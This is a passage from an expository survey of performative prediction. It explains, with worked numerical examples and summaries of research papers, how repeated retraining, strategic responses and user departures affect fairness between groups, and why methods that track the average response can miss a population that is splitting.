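Scores again start evenly spread from 0 to 1, with a true standard of 0.5. A cutoff of θ leads people in the larger group to raise their scores by 0.2θ and people in the smaller group to raise theirs by 0.01θ. The first cutoff, 0.5, therefore raises scores by 0.1 and 0.005, which moves the line between qualified and unqualified people to 0.6 in the larger group and 0.505 in the smaller.

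The institution has to choose one cutoff for both. Between 0.505 and 0.6, raising it by 0.01 corrects errors for 1 percent of the larger group and creates errors for 1 percent of the smaller one. That is a gain of 0.7 percent of the population against a loss of 0.3 percent, so the best fit is 0.6. By the same reasoning, each new cutoff is

θₜ₊₁ = 0.5 + 0.2θₜ,

which gives 0.5, 0.6, 0.62, 0.624 and so on. The distance to the stable point, 0.5/(1 − 0.2) = 0.625, shrinks by a factor of five each time. The table shows what happens after people have responded to each cutoff.

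| Cutoff | Larger group: lowest original score approved | Larger group: accuracy | Smaller group: lowest original score approved | Smaller group: accuracy | Smaller group: share of qualified people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.400 | 0.900 | 0.495 | 0.995 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.480 | 0.980 | 0.594 | 0.906 | 18.80% |
| 0.62 | 0.496 | 0.996 | 0.614 | 0.886 | 22.76% |
| 0.624 | 0.499 | 0.999 | 0.618 | 0.882 | 23.55% |
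| 0.625 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0.619 | 0.881 | 23.75% |

Overall accuracy rises from 92.9 to 96.4 percent, so an institution that monitored only this figure would judge the retraining a success. At the start, the larger group has lower accuracy, but its errors are approvals of unqualified people. Retraining removes these errors by refusing almost a quarter of the qualified people in the smaller group.

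The larger group alone determines the cutoff. If the smaller group made up 49 percent of the population instead of 30, the stable point would still be 0.625. If it made up 51 percent, the cutoff would settle at 0.505, and the predictor would err by wrongly approving almost 10 percent of the other group. The switch is this abrupt because scores are evenly spread and both kinds of error count equally. With other distributions, a group's influence depends on how many of its members score near the cutoff.

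An institution that knew exactly how people would respond and wanted the highest overall accuracy from a single cutoff would also choose 0.625, so looking ahead wouldn't help the smaller group here. The gap comes from the shared cutoff and the unequal budgets, not from retraining's failure to anticipate responses.

### Two assumptions about how people move

The stable point and the values 0.625 and 0.88 require people to respond from their original scores in every round. That might describe new applicants arriving each year, but not the same people building on earlier changes. Jin and colleagues' printed update, X⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = X⁽ᵗ⁾ + ηθ⁽ᵗ⁾, where η is the group's budget, instead adds each increase to the previous one. Under that rule the cutoff would grow by a fifth every round, from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.72 and 0.864, and by the fifth retraining it would exceed every score in the smaller group.

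Everyone in a group also moves by the same amount, even people who would have been approved anyway. In the models of Hu and colleagues and of Milli and colleagues, people move only if it gets them approved, and only as far as the cutoff. Their scores cluster there, which lets retraining stop at many different cutoffs.

If the members of a single group can raise their scores by up to 0.2 and the true standard is 0.5, a cutoff of 0.6 leads everyone who started between 0.4 and 0.6 to end up at exactly 0.6. Half of them are qualified, so refusing them all would be no more accurate than approving them all. Every cutoff from 0.6 to 0.7 is a best fit to the scores it produces.

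Milli and colleagues prove that the stable cutoffs in their model form a range like this one. The highest is the cutoff that an institution would choose if it anticipated people's responses and cared only about accuracy. Lower stable cutoffs are less accurate but place less burden on people. In the example, the burden at 0.6 is a quarter of the burden at 0.7. An institution that retrains could therefore stop at a less burdensome cutoff, although nothing in the procedure favors that outcome.

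### Groups that respond late

Groups may also differ in how soon they hear about a new model. Brown and colleagues represent this with k equally large groups that share the same response rule. The first group responds to the current model, the next to the model from one round earlier, and so on. In this special case, retraining converges to a stable point under the original condition of Perdomo and colleagues, ε < γ/β, so the stricter condition for populations with memory isn't necessary. At the stable point the model has stopped changing, so all groups respond to the same model and any difference caused by the delay disappears.

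A small change to the cutoff example shows what the delay does in the meantime. In this version, both groups have the larger budget, but the smaller group always responds to the previous cutoff. Each cutoff is the best fit to how the larger group responded to the one before it, which is how the smaller group is responding now. The smaller group therefore gets correct decisions in every round. The larger group responds to the current cutoff, so the predictor wrongly approves 10 percent of its members at first, then 2 percent, then 0.4 percent.

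Brown and colleagues also ran a simulation in which three groups were copies of the same 18,357 credit records. Over the first ten rounds, the group that responded fastest received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest, and then the groups converged. They had expected this gap to shrink if the lender retrained only every third round, once all the groups had caught up. With that schedule the gap was 2.09 percent, and they saw no clear advantage for either schedule.

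This disadvantage is temporary only if the model stops changing. A lender that kept changing its model for other reasons would renew the head start each time.

### Unequal investment in real skills

In the models discussed so far, nobody becomes more qualified. In *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally* (Liu, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), people decide whether to acquire a real qualification, such as a skill that an employer needs. The paper extends Coate and Loury's 1993 model of employers and workers.

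Becoming qualified costs a person C, which varies between people but has the same distribution in every group. Approval is worth w, whether or not the person is qualified. Let TPRₐ be the share of qualified members of group a that the institution approves, and FPRₐ the share of unqualified members. A person invests if

w(TPRₐ − FPRₐ) > C.

A person's incentive to invest therefore depends on how well the institution can tell qualified from unqualified members of their group. After people decide whether to invest, the institution updates its rule to maximize its profit, and the next people respond to the new rule.

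If some rule could identify every qualified person in every group, the only equilibrium in which anyone invests would have the same share of qualified people in all groups. When no such rule exists, the groups can settle at different levels. For example, suppose w is 1 and costs in both groups are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A test passes 90 percent of qualified and 10 percent of unqualified people in group A, but 70 and 20 percent in group B. If the institution approves everyone who passes, 80 percent of group A and 50 percent of group B will invest. The gap arises only because the test is less informative about group B.

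Liu and colleagues show that separate rules for each group lead to the best outcome if a perfect rule exists within each group, but can otherwise trap a group that starts with few qualified members. Suppose the institution gains 1 from approving a qualified person and loses 1 from approving an unqualified one, and group B starts with only 20 percent of its members qualified. Those who pass the test then include more unqualified people (16 percent of the group) than qualified ones (14 percent). An institution with a separate rule for group B would refuse everyone in the group, so nobody in it would have a reason to invest again.

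If the two groups were equally large and shared one rule, the profit from group A would keep the test in use, and the qualified share of group B would rise to 50 percent in the next round. The separate rule would also have led to 50 percent if 30 percent of group B had been qualified at the start.

Subsidies also work differently when effort produces real skill. Liu and colleagues find that lowering the cost of investment raises the proportion of the disadvantaged group that is qualified at equilibrium, even when no perfect rule exists. If a subsidy cut group B's costs by a fifth in the example, the qualified proportion of the group would rise from 50 to 62.5 percent. The subsidy that Hu and colleagues found harmful paid for gaming, which gave the institution a reason to raise its standard.

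### Labels that the model makes itself

Liu and colleagues assume that the institution knows every error rate exactly, as if it had unlimited data. In *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents* (2024), the decision-maker instead learns from samples and, because human labels are expensive, adds examples that its own model has labeled.

Labels of this kind can hide the effects of people's response. In the example from Jin and colleagues, suppose the lender labels a random part of each year's applicants with its current cutoff, 0.5, instead of waiting to see whether they repay. If fewer than half the labels come from real outcomes, the best-fitting cutoff stays at 0.5. The larger group then keeps getting undeserved approvals, and the smaller group avoids the refusals that retraining on real outcomes would have caused. If the lender had started with a cutoff too strict for the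 smaller group, its own labels would have kept that cutoff in place too.

### Steering groups towards equality

If people can really improve, an institution can also use their response to reduce inequality. In *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024) ask whether a firm could choose a hiring policy so that, once workers have adapted to it, two groups are equally productive and have equal hiring rates, equal error rates and equally reliable decisions from the firm. With fixed populations, these three forms of equal treatment generally conflict unless the groups are equally productive or the predictions are perfect. A firm that changes how workers invest may be able to make the groups equally productive.

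Somerstep and colleagues prove that no policy in this model can equalize both productivity and error rates across two groups when one starts with lower skills or finds it harder to improve them. That group needs a stronger incentive to catch up, so the firm would have to give it a different hiring threshold. But the firm's assessment is equally accurate for both groups, so different thresholds would produce different error rates.

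The conflict can disappear when workers have several skills and the firm can weight them differently for each group. In this model, a worker's score is the weighted sum of their skills, and the chance of being hired rises with the score. Workers invest more in a skill if it has a higher weight, and less if investing in it costs them more. Some skills can't change, so their weights affect who gets hired but not what anyone learns.

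Four skills are enough for an example. Workers can improve skills 1 and 2 but not skills 3 and 4, and productivity depends equally on skills 1 and 3. Before anyone responds, every skill varies independently around 0 with variance 1 in both groups. The cost of improving by a is a²/2 in the advantaged group and a² in the disadvantaged one, so the best investment in a skill is its weight in the first case and half its weight in the second. The firm uses these weights:

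| | Skill 1 | Skill 2 | Skill 3 | Skill 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantaged group | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Disadvantaged group | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both groups raise skill 1 by one unit, so they become equally productive. The advantaged group also raises skill 2, which has no effect on productivity. Scores now have a mean of 2 and a variance of 4 in both groups, and they are as closely related to productivity in one group as in the other. If skills are normally distributed, the two groups therefore have the same hiring rates and error rates.

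Somerstep and colleagues prove that a large set of such policies exists when there are enough skills of both kinds. Their proof assumes normally distributed skills, quadratic costs, and a disadvantage in either starting skills or costs but not both, although they give a numerical example with both. Equality holds only after everyone has adapted, and the theory doesn't cover how groups fare before then.

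The larger practical obstacle is that the firm needs a correct model of how each worker would respond to policies it has never used, and a way to compute the best policy from that model. Repeated retraining needs neither. An institution can steer groups towards equality, but there is no reason to expect retraining for accuracy to do so by itself.

### The price of equal outcomes

In the example with four skills, the groups are equal on average, but people with the same skills may have different chances of being hired if they belong to different groups. If the firm converts scores into chances with the usual logistic curve, a worker whose skills are 1, 0, 0 and 0 has an 88 percent chance of being hired in the disadvantaged group and a 73 percent chance in the advantaged one.

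*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (Penn and Patty, 2026) argues that results such as those of Somerstep and colleagues implicitly rely on this kind of differential treatment. In its model, people choose whether to comply with a requirement, and an institution decides how to classify them and how much a favorable decision is worth, which the paper calls the stakes. The institution first adds randomness to its decisions until both groups have the same error rates. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both comply at the same rate.

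This always works, but it may require giving people different rewards for the same decision. Suppose the cost of complying is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and averages 0 in group X and 1 in group Y. Without any reward, 50 percent of X and 16 percent of Y would comply because their costs are negative. Penn and Patty bring both groups to 50 percent by making a favorable decision worthless to group X and valuable to group Y. The institution could reward group X too, but it would always have to reward group Y more.

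Equal stakes can equalize compliance if neither group has higher costs throughout the distribution. If group X's costs have a standard deviation of 2 instead of 1, the same reward can lead 84 percent of each group to comply. In another example, where group Y's average cost is −1, the only common stakes that equalize the groups penalize compliance. Compliance then falls from 50 percent in X and 84 percent in Y to 16 percent in both.

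Group-specific rules raise a further problem if people know about them. *Partial Fairness Awareness* (Lv, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how members of an advantaged group can exploit a published fairness constraint and widen the gap between groups, and how keeping the constraint secret leads to more qualified people being refused.

Penn and Patty don't conclude that different stakes are wrong, and they note that means-tested benefits and income-scaled fines already use them. But their result limits what common stakes can achieve. If complying costs everyone something, and one group's costs are a fixed multiple of the other's, as in the model of Milli and colleagues, common stakes can equalize the groups only if nobody complies or everybody does.

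## Theory: groups that leave when they are served badly

In most of the models so far, people stay in the data even when a predictor serves them badly. If they leave instead, like the non-native speakers who give up on a voice assistant, a feedback loop can form. A small group has little weight in the average loss, so the predictor tends to make more errors on it. When members leave, the group has even less weight in the next round of training, and its loss rises again.

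The loop occurs only if the model has to trade accuracy on one group for accuracy on another. If one model fits everyone perfectly and data are plentiful, its errors don't depend on the groups' sizes.

### Arrivals, departures and instability

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model a service whose operator doesn't know which group each user belongs to, or even how many groups there are. The expected number of users in group k follows the rule

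λₖ(t+1) = λₖ(t) × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

Rₖ is group k's average loss under the current model, ν(Rₖ) is the fraction of its users who stay, and bₖ is the number of new users it gains each round. The fraction who stay falls as the loss rises. The operator retrains the model every round on current users.

In one simulation, two groups start with 1,000 users each and gain another 1,000 per round. The share of a group that leaves equals the classifier's error rate on that group. At first a single boundary classifies both groups with similar, high accuracy. Random fluctuations then make one group slightly smaller, and retraining improves accuracy for the larger group at the smaller one's expense. After 500 rounds, almost none of the data come from the smaller group.

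Hashimoto and colleagues also prove when this kind of drift will happen. Suppose K groups are equally large, all have the same loss R, and retraining would keep them that way. If the loss function is strongly convex, this balance is unstable whenever

largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ > K(1 − ν(R)) / |ν′(R)|.

Each row of G is the slope of one group's loss with respect to the model, and H is the curvature of the average loss. The left side measures how much the groups' losses change when their sizes change slightly and the operator refits the model. On the right, 1 − ν(R) is the fraction of users who leave each round, and ν′(R) is how sharply retention falls as the loss rises.

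In the paper's simplest example, members of group 1 have the value 1, members of group 2 have the value −1, and the model predicts one number for everybody. The loss is the squared error, and a fraction exp(−R) of each group stays, where R is that group's loss. When the groups are the same size, the best prediction is 0 and both losses are 1. The left side of the stability condition is then 4 and the right side is about 3.4, so the balance is unstable.

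The balance is unstable because a small disturbance grows. Suppose group 1 has 100 more users than at the balance and group 2 has 100 fewer. About 37 of the extra 100 will stay. The prediction has also moved towards group 1, so about 74 of its members stay who would otherwise have left. The surplus is therefore about 110 in the next round, and it continues to grow.

Faster turnover can prevent this. If only a fraction exp(−2R) of users stayed, most users in any round would be new, and new users arrive in equal numbers from both groups. A small surplus would then shrink by about a third every round.

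In the unstable case, the prediction approaches 1. Group 1 eventually keeps nearly all its members and grows without limit, while group 2 shrinks from 1.58 to 1.02 times its arrivals per round. Group 2's share goes to zero mainly because group 1 keeps growing.

If the predictor minimizes absolute error instead of squared error, the best prediction equals the larger group's value whenever the groups differ in size, and no retention function can make the balance between the groups stable. Hashimoto and colleagues proposed worst-case training as a remedy and tried it in a study with users of a text autocomplete system.

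### From 70 percent to everyone in six rounds

The algebra is simpler in the example from Jin and colleagues in which group A (value 1) drives out group B (value 0), because there are no arrivals. The best fit under squared loss is the average value, which equals A's share of the population, p. A's loss is then (1 − p)² and B's is p², and A's share rises each round by a tenth of the difference.

| Round | Fitted value and A's share | A's loss | B's loss | Average loss |
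|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.090 | 0.490 | 0.210 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.068 | 0.548 | 0.192 |
| 2 | 0.788 | 0.045 | 0.621 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.846 | 0.024 | 0.715 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.915 | 0.007 | 0.837 | 0.078 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.002 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | no members left | 0 |

The average loss falls every round while B's loss doubles. (In the last step the rule would give a share of 1.097, so it needs a cap at 1.)

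The difference between the losses is p² − (1 − p)² = 2p − 1, so the new share is p + 0.1(2p − 1), and

pₜ₊₁ − ½ = 1.2 (pₜ − ½).

Equal shares are a fixed point, but any deviation from them grows by a factor of 1.2 per round. If either A or B started with 51 percent, it would have the whole population after 22 rounds.

Jin and colleagues' theory guarantees a unique stable point only under the condition for populations with memory, ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε bounds the response to both the model and the previous population. For squared loss β = γ, so ε must be below ½. The response to the model is within this limit, since changing the fitted value by d changes the next share by only 0.2d. But if two populations have the same model and their shares differ by d, their shares will still differ by d in the next round, so the sensitivity to the current population is 1 and the example breaks the condition.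 It has three stable points: all A, all B, and an equal split that lasts only until something disturbs it.

Arrivals would change this. Suppose each round new users replace a fraction m of the population, half of them from each group. Deviations from equal shares are then multiplied by 1.2(1 − m) each round, so they die out if m is more than one sixth. The general theorem requires m to be more than one half, which is much stricter than necessary here. If m is only 0.1, A's share settles at 95 percent. The other 5 percent are new members of B, who all leave after one round. An operator would still see data from group B every round, but only from first-time users.

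### Fairness constraints that push a group out

*Group Retention When Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (Zhang, Tekin and colleagues, 2019) uses a similar rule for arrivals and departures. The decision-maker can set a different cutoff for each of two groups but must satisfy a fairness constraint in every round.

They prove that a group whose share starts to fall will keep losing share if decisions always become better for a growing group and worse for a shrinking one. The proof assumes that the population is growing at first and that the groups' initial shares match their shares of arrivals. With fixed score distributions, the ratio of group a to group b approaches

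(βₐ/β_b) × (1 − π_b)/(1 − πₐ),

where β is a group's arrivals per round and π is the fraction of its members who finally stay each round. With equal arrivals and retention of 90 and 50 percent, the better-served group ends up five times as large. The other group vanishes only if it has no arrivals or if the first group stops losing members.

Zhang and colleagues show that three common constraints can each produce this loop when people leave because of errors: the same cutoff for both groups, equal approval rates, and equal rates of wrongful approval. Without a constraint, each group would get the cutoff that suits it best, whatever its size. A constraint ties the two cutoffs together, so the best compromise depends on the groups' sizes and moves towards what suits the larger one.

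A constraint can therefore cause people to leave who would otherwise have stayed. For example, a diagnostic app might give each user a risk score. Thirty percent of group A and 10 percent of group B have the disease, and a single cutoff separates the sick from the healthy without error. Each round, 600 people from A and 400 from B join, and the fraction of each group that stays is 0.9 minus its error rate. With this cutoff, both groups keep 90 percent of their members, so B makes up 40 percent of users.

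Now suppose a rule requires the app to flag the same proportion of each group. Because A is larger, flagging 30 percent of both groups minimizes errors, but it wrongly flags 20 percent of group B. B's retention falls to 70 percent, and its share of users falls from 40 to 18 percent. B's error rate rises only once in this example. But when the scores of healthy and sick people overlap, the cutoffs move gradually, and each round of departures can increase B's errors further.

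The same rule could have the opposite effect in lending, where applicants may leave because the lender refuses them. The effect depends on whether the constraint equalizes whatever makes people leave. When people leave because of the error rate, Zhang and colleagues find that equalizing each group's loss keeps the groups in proportion to their arrivals. However, this can mean serving one group worse without helping the other. If the lowest possible error rates were 10 percent for A and 20 percent for B, equal loss would require raising A's error rate to 20 percent. Under the app's retention rule, A would lose a third of its users and B would gain none.

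A group's exit can also speed up when decisions change the people in each group. Suppose the growing group suits a higher cutoff, so the decision-maker raises both cutoffs and rejects more qualified people. Some of these people leave, and others work to raise their scores well above the cutoff. Fewer qualified people remain near the cutoff, so raising it again would reject fewer of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that the gap between the groups then grows faster than it would with fixed distributions, provided these changes are slow compared with the changes in shares and cutoffs.

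A decision-maker rarely knows why people leave, which makes it hard to choose the right constraint. Another approach is to optimize for retention directly. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness: Retention-Optimized Two-Sided Matching* (2026) takes this approach. In its experiments, its method kept more users than a method based on fair exposure, even at the fairness method's best setting.

### Why coexistence is hard to sustain

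*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (Saig and Rosenfeld, 2025) shows that the loop doesn't depend on a particular retention rule. The paper treats a model's accuracy on a group as that group's evolutionary fitness, so groups with higher accuracy gain share from the others. If the operator trains a model once and never updates it, the group that the model serves best eventually takes over, even if it started as a minority.

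With retraining, the outcome can depend on each group's initial share of the population. Saig and Rosenfeld prove that if the operator always deploys the most accurate classifier available for the current population, every stable equilibrium contains only one group. Equilibria with several groups can exist, but they are unstable.

For two groups, the proof can be drawn as a graph. The overall accuracy of any fixed classifier is an average of its accuracy on each group, weighted by the groups' shares, so it is a straight line when plotted against one group's share. The best attainable accuracy at each point is the highest of these lines, so its graph can only bend upwards. Group shares move uphill on this graph, and the stable peaks are at its ends, where one group makes up the whole population. Overall accuracy is at least as high there as at the start, so an operator tracking overall accuracy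 would see no sign of trouble.

Practical training methods don't maximize accuracy exactly, and their flaws can protect a minority. One example is a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training record. Suppose there are two classes, with most of group A in one and most of group B in the other, and the labels of each group's common class contain errors. A classifier trained only on A copies the errors in A's common class. Because that class is rare in B, the classifier is more accurate for B than for A. Likewise, a classifier trained only on B is more accurate for A. Whichever group becomes scarce therefore gets more accurate predictions, and both groups remain.

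An operator who knows the groups can also create such an advantage deliberately. Saig and Rosenfeld show that if p is the groups' actual shares and p\* is the unstable mixed equilibrium, training as if the shares were 2p\* − p makes that equilibrium stable. In Jin and colleagues' example, groups that make up 70 and 30 percent of the population would count as 30 and 70 percent in training. The deviation from equal shares would then shrink by a fifth every round instead of growing by a fifth.

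These results describe the long run and leave out arrivals and other outside forces, so they don't show how quickly a group would disappear. But they make equal accuracy harder to interpret. At any equilibrium with several groups, all the remaining groups have the same accuracy, but this may be because groups with lower accuracy have already left.

### When people can move to another provider

A group that leaves one service may join another. In *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*, Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) study a model in which several providers each retrain on their own users and every group shifts towards the providers that predict it best. They prove that the total loss over all groups never rises, although the loss for a particular group may rise. Apart from fragile exceptions, every stable state assigns each group to a single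 provider.

If Jin and colleagues' example had two providers, one would end up serving group A and the other group B, both with zero loss. If both providers start with the same mix of users, a small difference between them is enough to start separating the groups, through the same instability that drives group B out when there is only one provider.

But a second provider doesn't always help the smallest group. Suppose three groups have the values 0, 1 and 5 and make up 45, 45 and 10 percent of the population. Each provider predicts one number for all its users, and the loss is the squared error. In the best arrangement, one provider serves the two large groups and the other serves the small one, whose loss is then zero. But if one provider starts with only the group with the value 0 and the other with the remaining two, the second provider predicts 1.73. No group gains by switching, because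 even the group with the value 1 has a lower loss there than with a provider that predicts 0. The small group has a loss of 10.7, and the average loss over the population is almost six times as high as in the best arrangement.

Dean and colleagues point out that finding the best arrangement is a form of k-means clustering, which is computationally hard in general, so we shouldn't expect simple retraining to find it. Even the best arrangement may serve a very small group badly if there are fewer providers than groups.

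Adding a provider can also make some people worse off. Suppose three equally large groups have the values 0, 1 and 2. A single provider predicts 1, which is exactly right for the middle group. With two providers, the middle group shares a provider with one of the others, and its loss rises from 0 to 0.25, although the average loss falls from 0.67 to 0.17. In simulations by Dean and colleagues with 50 groups, total loss also falls as providers are added, but some groups' losses rise.

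### When specialization becomes segregation

Whether separation is good for a minority depends partly on what else people get from a provider. Speech recognition users mostly want accuracy, so non-native speakers lose little by using a different product from native speakers. On a job site, the other users are part of the service, so a minority with its own site might get accurate recommendations but reach fewer employers. Dean and colleagues acknowledge that independent retraining can have undesirable results where groups should be represented proportionally across providers.

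Separation can also happen when one model could have served everyone. *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice* (Narang, Dean and colleagues, 2026) studies users who each have a habitual platform and choose it with probability τ. Otherwise, they pick the platform with the lowest loss for them. The paper proves that when τ is at least one half, a platform can end up with arbitrarily high loss over the whole population, even though some model has low loss for everyone.

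A simple case shows how a platform can become this specialized. Suppose the outcome is the sum of two features, and the second feature is zero for all of a platform's users. The platform can learn the correct weight for the first feature and predict its users' outcomes perfectly, but its data contain no information about the weight for the second. People whose second feature is not zero get bad predictions, so they stay away, and the platform never collects the data it would need to serve them. If they wanted to leave their current provider because of its prices or privacy policy, they would have no good alternative.

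Narang and colleagues propose that platforms query their competitors' models about people outside their own user base and train partly on the predictions. They prove that this limits a platform's loss over the whole population if the predictions are accurate enough. A platform could query a known market leader, for example, or the provider that each kind of user prefers. It would still need to know the features of people outside its user base.

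Competition for users doesn't guarantee that any provider will serve a minority. In *A Market for Accuracy* (2025), providers compete for market share. People choose among the providers that make correct predictions for them, and go without service if there are none. The market can have several equilibria, which differ in how many people get any service.

People may also have less choice than the number of providers suggests. *Market Games for Generative Models* (2026) derives conditions under which platforms that license models from separate developers all choose the same model. A group that this model serves badly could then switch platforms without getting better predictions.

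## Why methods that track the average response can miss a split

A lender that retrains repeatedly reacts to changes in its applicants only after they happen. It could instead measure how applicants respond to different models and take that into account when choosing one. The average response is the easiest to measure, and several methods rely on it. These methods work well when all applicants change in similar ways, but they can be badly wrong about a population that is splitting.

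### Learning the response before choosing a model

The case for anticipating people's response is that retraining can converge to the worst possible model, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows. In a simple version of the paper's example, the model is a single number θ, and the loss is θ²/2 − θz. When the model θ is deployed, everyone's value becomes z = 0.75θ. The best fit to the current data is θ = z, so each round of retraining multiplies θ by 0.75, and θ converges to 0. But the loss of a deployed model is θ²/2 − 0.75θ² = −θ²/4, which is highest at θ = 0.

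Miller and colleagues propose a two-stage method that first learns how people respond (steps 1 to 3) and then uses the result to choose a model.

1. Deploy many randomly chosen models and record one person's data under each.
2. Use least squares to fit a line, z = μθ, which estimates how far the data move for each unit of change in the model.
3. Deploy the model θ = 0 repeatedly to collect records z₀ of people who aren't responding to anything.
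4. Choose the θ with the lowest average loss on the simulated records z₀ + μθ.

With d parameters, the two-stage method needs on the order of d/Δ samples to get within Δ of the lowest possible loss. Standard methods that treat the loss as a black box need on the order of d²/Δ². In a credit simulation, the two-stage method converged after a few thousand samples, while a black-box method had not fully converged after a million.

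Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, adjust the model gradually instead. Their method, performative gradient descent, splits the slope of the loss into two parts. One is the change in loss when θ changes and the data stay fixed, which is all that ordinary retraining uses. The other is the change in loss because the data move. If the data are normally distributed with mean m(θ) and a fixed covariance Σ, the second part is the average of

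ℓ(z; θ) × (dm/dθ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − m).

This weights losses positively on records that will become more common as the mean moves, and negatively on records that will become rarer. The learner estimates dm/dθ by taking a few ordinary training steps and comparing the average record after each.

Both methods also need people to finish responding before the learner measures them. If people make only half of their eventual change in the first round, a learner who measures them then will estimate half the true response. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, extend their method to populations that adapt slowly.

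### When the average is enough

The two-stage method is right if every record moves by the same amount μθ, as in the lending model of Perdomo and colleagues. Miller and colleagues call this a location family. They also study location-scale families, in which the model can stretch the distribution as well as shift it. Neither shifting nor stretching can turn a single score's distribution from one peak into two.

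Even stretching can mislead a learner who tracks only the mean. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an outcome always has mean m, but its standard deviation is proportional to the prediction θ. Suppose the standard deviation equals θ. Because the mean never changes, the learner would find no response and predict m, for an average squared error of m². Predicting m/2 would halve the error, because the smaller prediction makes the outcome less variable.

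If the loss is linear in the data, tracking the average response can be enough even when people respond differently. Izzo and colleagues give the example of a seller setting prices to maximize revenue. At a given price, revenue depends only on total demand, so it doesn't matter whether every customer buys a little less or a few stop buying. Their method finds the best prices in a simulation with five goods, while full retraining stays at the maximum price for each.

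Lending decisions usually depend on who crosses a cutoff, which the average doesn't determine.

### The same average with different decisions

Suppose unqualified applicants have scores spread evenly from 0 to 1. In one population, everyone raises their score by 1. In the other, a random half raise their scores by 2 and the rest do nothing. The average rises from 0.5 to 1.5 in both, but the shares above a given cutoff differ:

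| Cutoff | Everyone moves by 1 | Half move by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 80% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.8 | 20% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 50% |

A lender that wants to approve at most 10 percent of these applicants, and assumes that everyone moved by 1, would set the cutoff at 1.9. If half of them had moved by 2, it would approve 50 percent, and it would need a cutoff of 2.8 to meet its target. Collecting more data on the average wouldn't help, because the lender already has the average right.

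The same problem arises in Conger and colleagues' model of applicants and a classifier, where the population can settle into two peaks. The resting population in the earlier worked example has two components, centered on scores of 0 and 4.5. If the learner raises the classifier's parameter x to 6, the cutoff is 3 and 18 percent of people belong to the upper component, so the average score is 0.82. A learner who knew this average but assumed the whole original population had shifted to it would expect 7 percent of people to score above the cutoff, when 17 percent actually do.

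A straight line can also misrepresent how the average itself moves. In this example, the average barely changes when x is near 0, because almost everyone is in the upper component. Raising x to 4.5 would move about half of them to the lower component, but a learner who tested only small changes near 0 would conclude that people hardly respond to the classifier.

Performative gradient descent can in principle represent several clusters, because Izzo and colleagues allow the population to be a mixture of normal distributions whose means move separately. In their two-cluster experiment, however, they gave the algorithm each record's cluster and assumed that each cluster's share of the population stays fixed. In the worked example, the centers stay at 0 and 4.5 for every value of x, and only the shares change. Even with the correct cluster labels, this method would therefore estimate that neither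 center moves and that nobody is responding.

### A mean-based learner compared with gradient descent

In a 2024 simulation of a population that splits, Conger and colleagues tested a mean-based method that they describe as state of the art, citing Miller and colleagues. The learner perturbs x at random, records the population's mean after people respond, fits a line to the results, and sets x to the best value according to that line. They compared this method with plain gradient descent, in which the learner keeps adjusting x to reduce its loss on the current population without trying to predict how people will respond.

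The mean-based learner kept x at about 0. Gradient descent moved x to the right and reached a lower loss, −1.89. (The loss can be negative because it includes more than classification errors. For example, it subtracts the population's penalty for moving.) Conger and colleagues explain that the mean-based learner detected the shift in the average but not the second peak, so it underestimated the effect of the people who had split off.

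Gradient descent did better because it used the actual current population, including the people who had already crossed. The mean-based learner instead used a forecast that got the shape of the population's distribution wrong.

This is a single simulated setting in which people don't influence each other, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often it does. The setting also favors gradient descent, because the learner and the population are playing a zero-sum game. If the loss they compete over is convex in x, the point where gradient descent settles is also the best choice for a learner with perfect foresight, so anticipating the response gives no advantage. Anticipating the response does reduce the loss in the simulations of Miller and colleagues and of Izzo and colleagues, where the response fits their assumptions and the game isn't zero-sum in this way.

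### Measuring the loss instead of the average person

A learner can account for how people respond to a model without modeling their responses. In *Trust-Region Optimization for Performative Prediction without Response Modeling*, Du, Xie and Dong (2026) measure how the response changes the loss. In each round, the learner deploys the current model, then one altered version per parameter, with that parameter slightly changed. It calculates the current model's average loss on each of the resulting populations. If an altered version leads some people to cross a cutoff, this affects the loss even if the average across people hasn't changed.

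The learner uses these measurements to choose a new model within a limited distance of the current one and deploys it as a trial. It keeps the new model if the loss falls by enough compared with the prediction. It shortens the permitted distance after a failed trial and can lengthen it after a successful one.

Du and colleagues compared this method with the two-stage method and performative gradient descent on American credit and income records, using assumed rules for how people respond. They gave each method the same total number of samples and measured how close it came to a stationary point, where small changes to the model no longer affect the average loss once people's responses are included.

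When everyone followed the same linear rule, both older methods came closer to a stationary point than the new one. The new method came closer when people with different true outcomes moved in opposite directions. In that case the older methods stalled or got worse, and the two-stage method finished further from a stationary point than it had started. If the groups moving in opposite directions are equally large, their average movement is zero however strongly they respond.

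In another experiment, Du and colleagues varied the mix of two types of people, each with its own linear response. The average response was linear for every mix, as the two-stage method assumes. The older methods still worked well only when almost everyone was the same type, and became unstable or failed for many of the mixes in between. A good fit to the average response therefore does not show that these methods will work.

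They also held the average response fixed and varied how much individuals differed from it. Larger differences made the problem harder for their own method, while the number of distinct types mattered less. They didn't run the older methods in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much performance those methods would have lost.

The new method needs many deployments, twelve per round for a model with ten parameters. Du and colleagues point out that a trial model can affect people even if the learner then rejects it. The method is also still designed to achieve a low average loss, so it can account for a split without doing anything to prevent one.

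### What minimizing average loss does to the population

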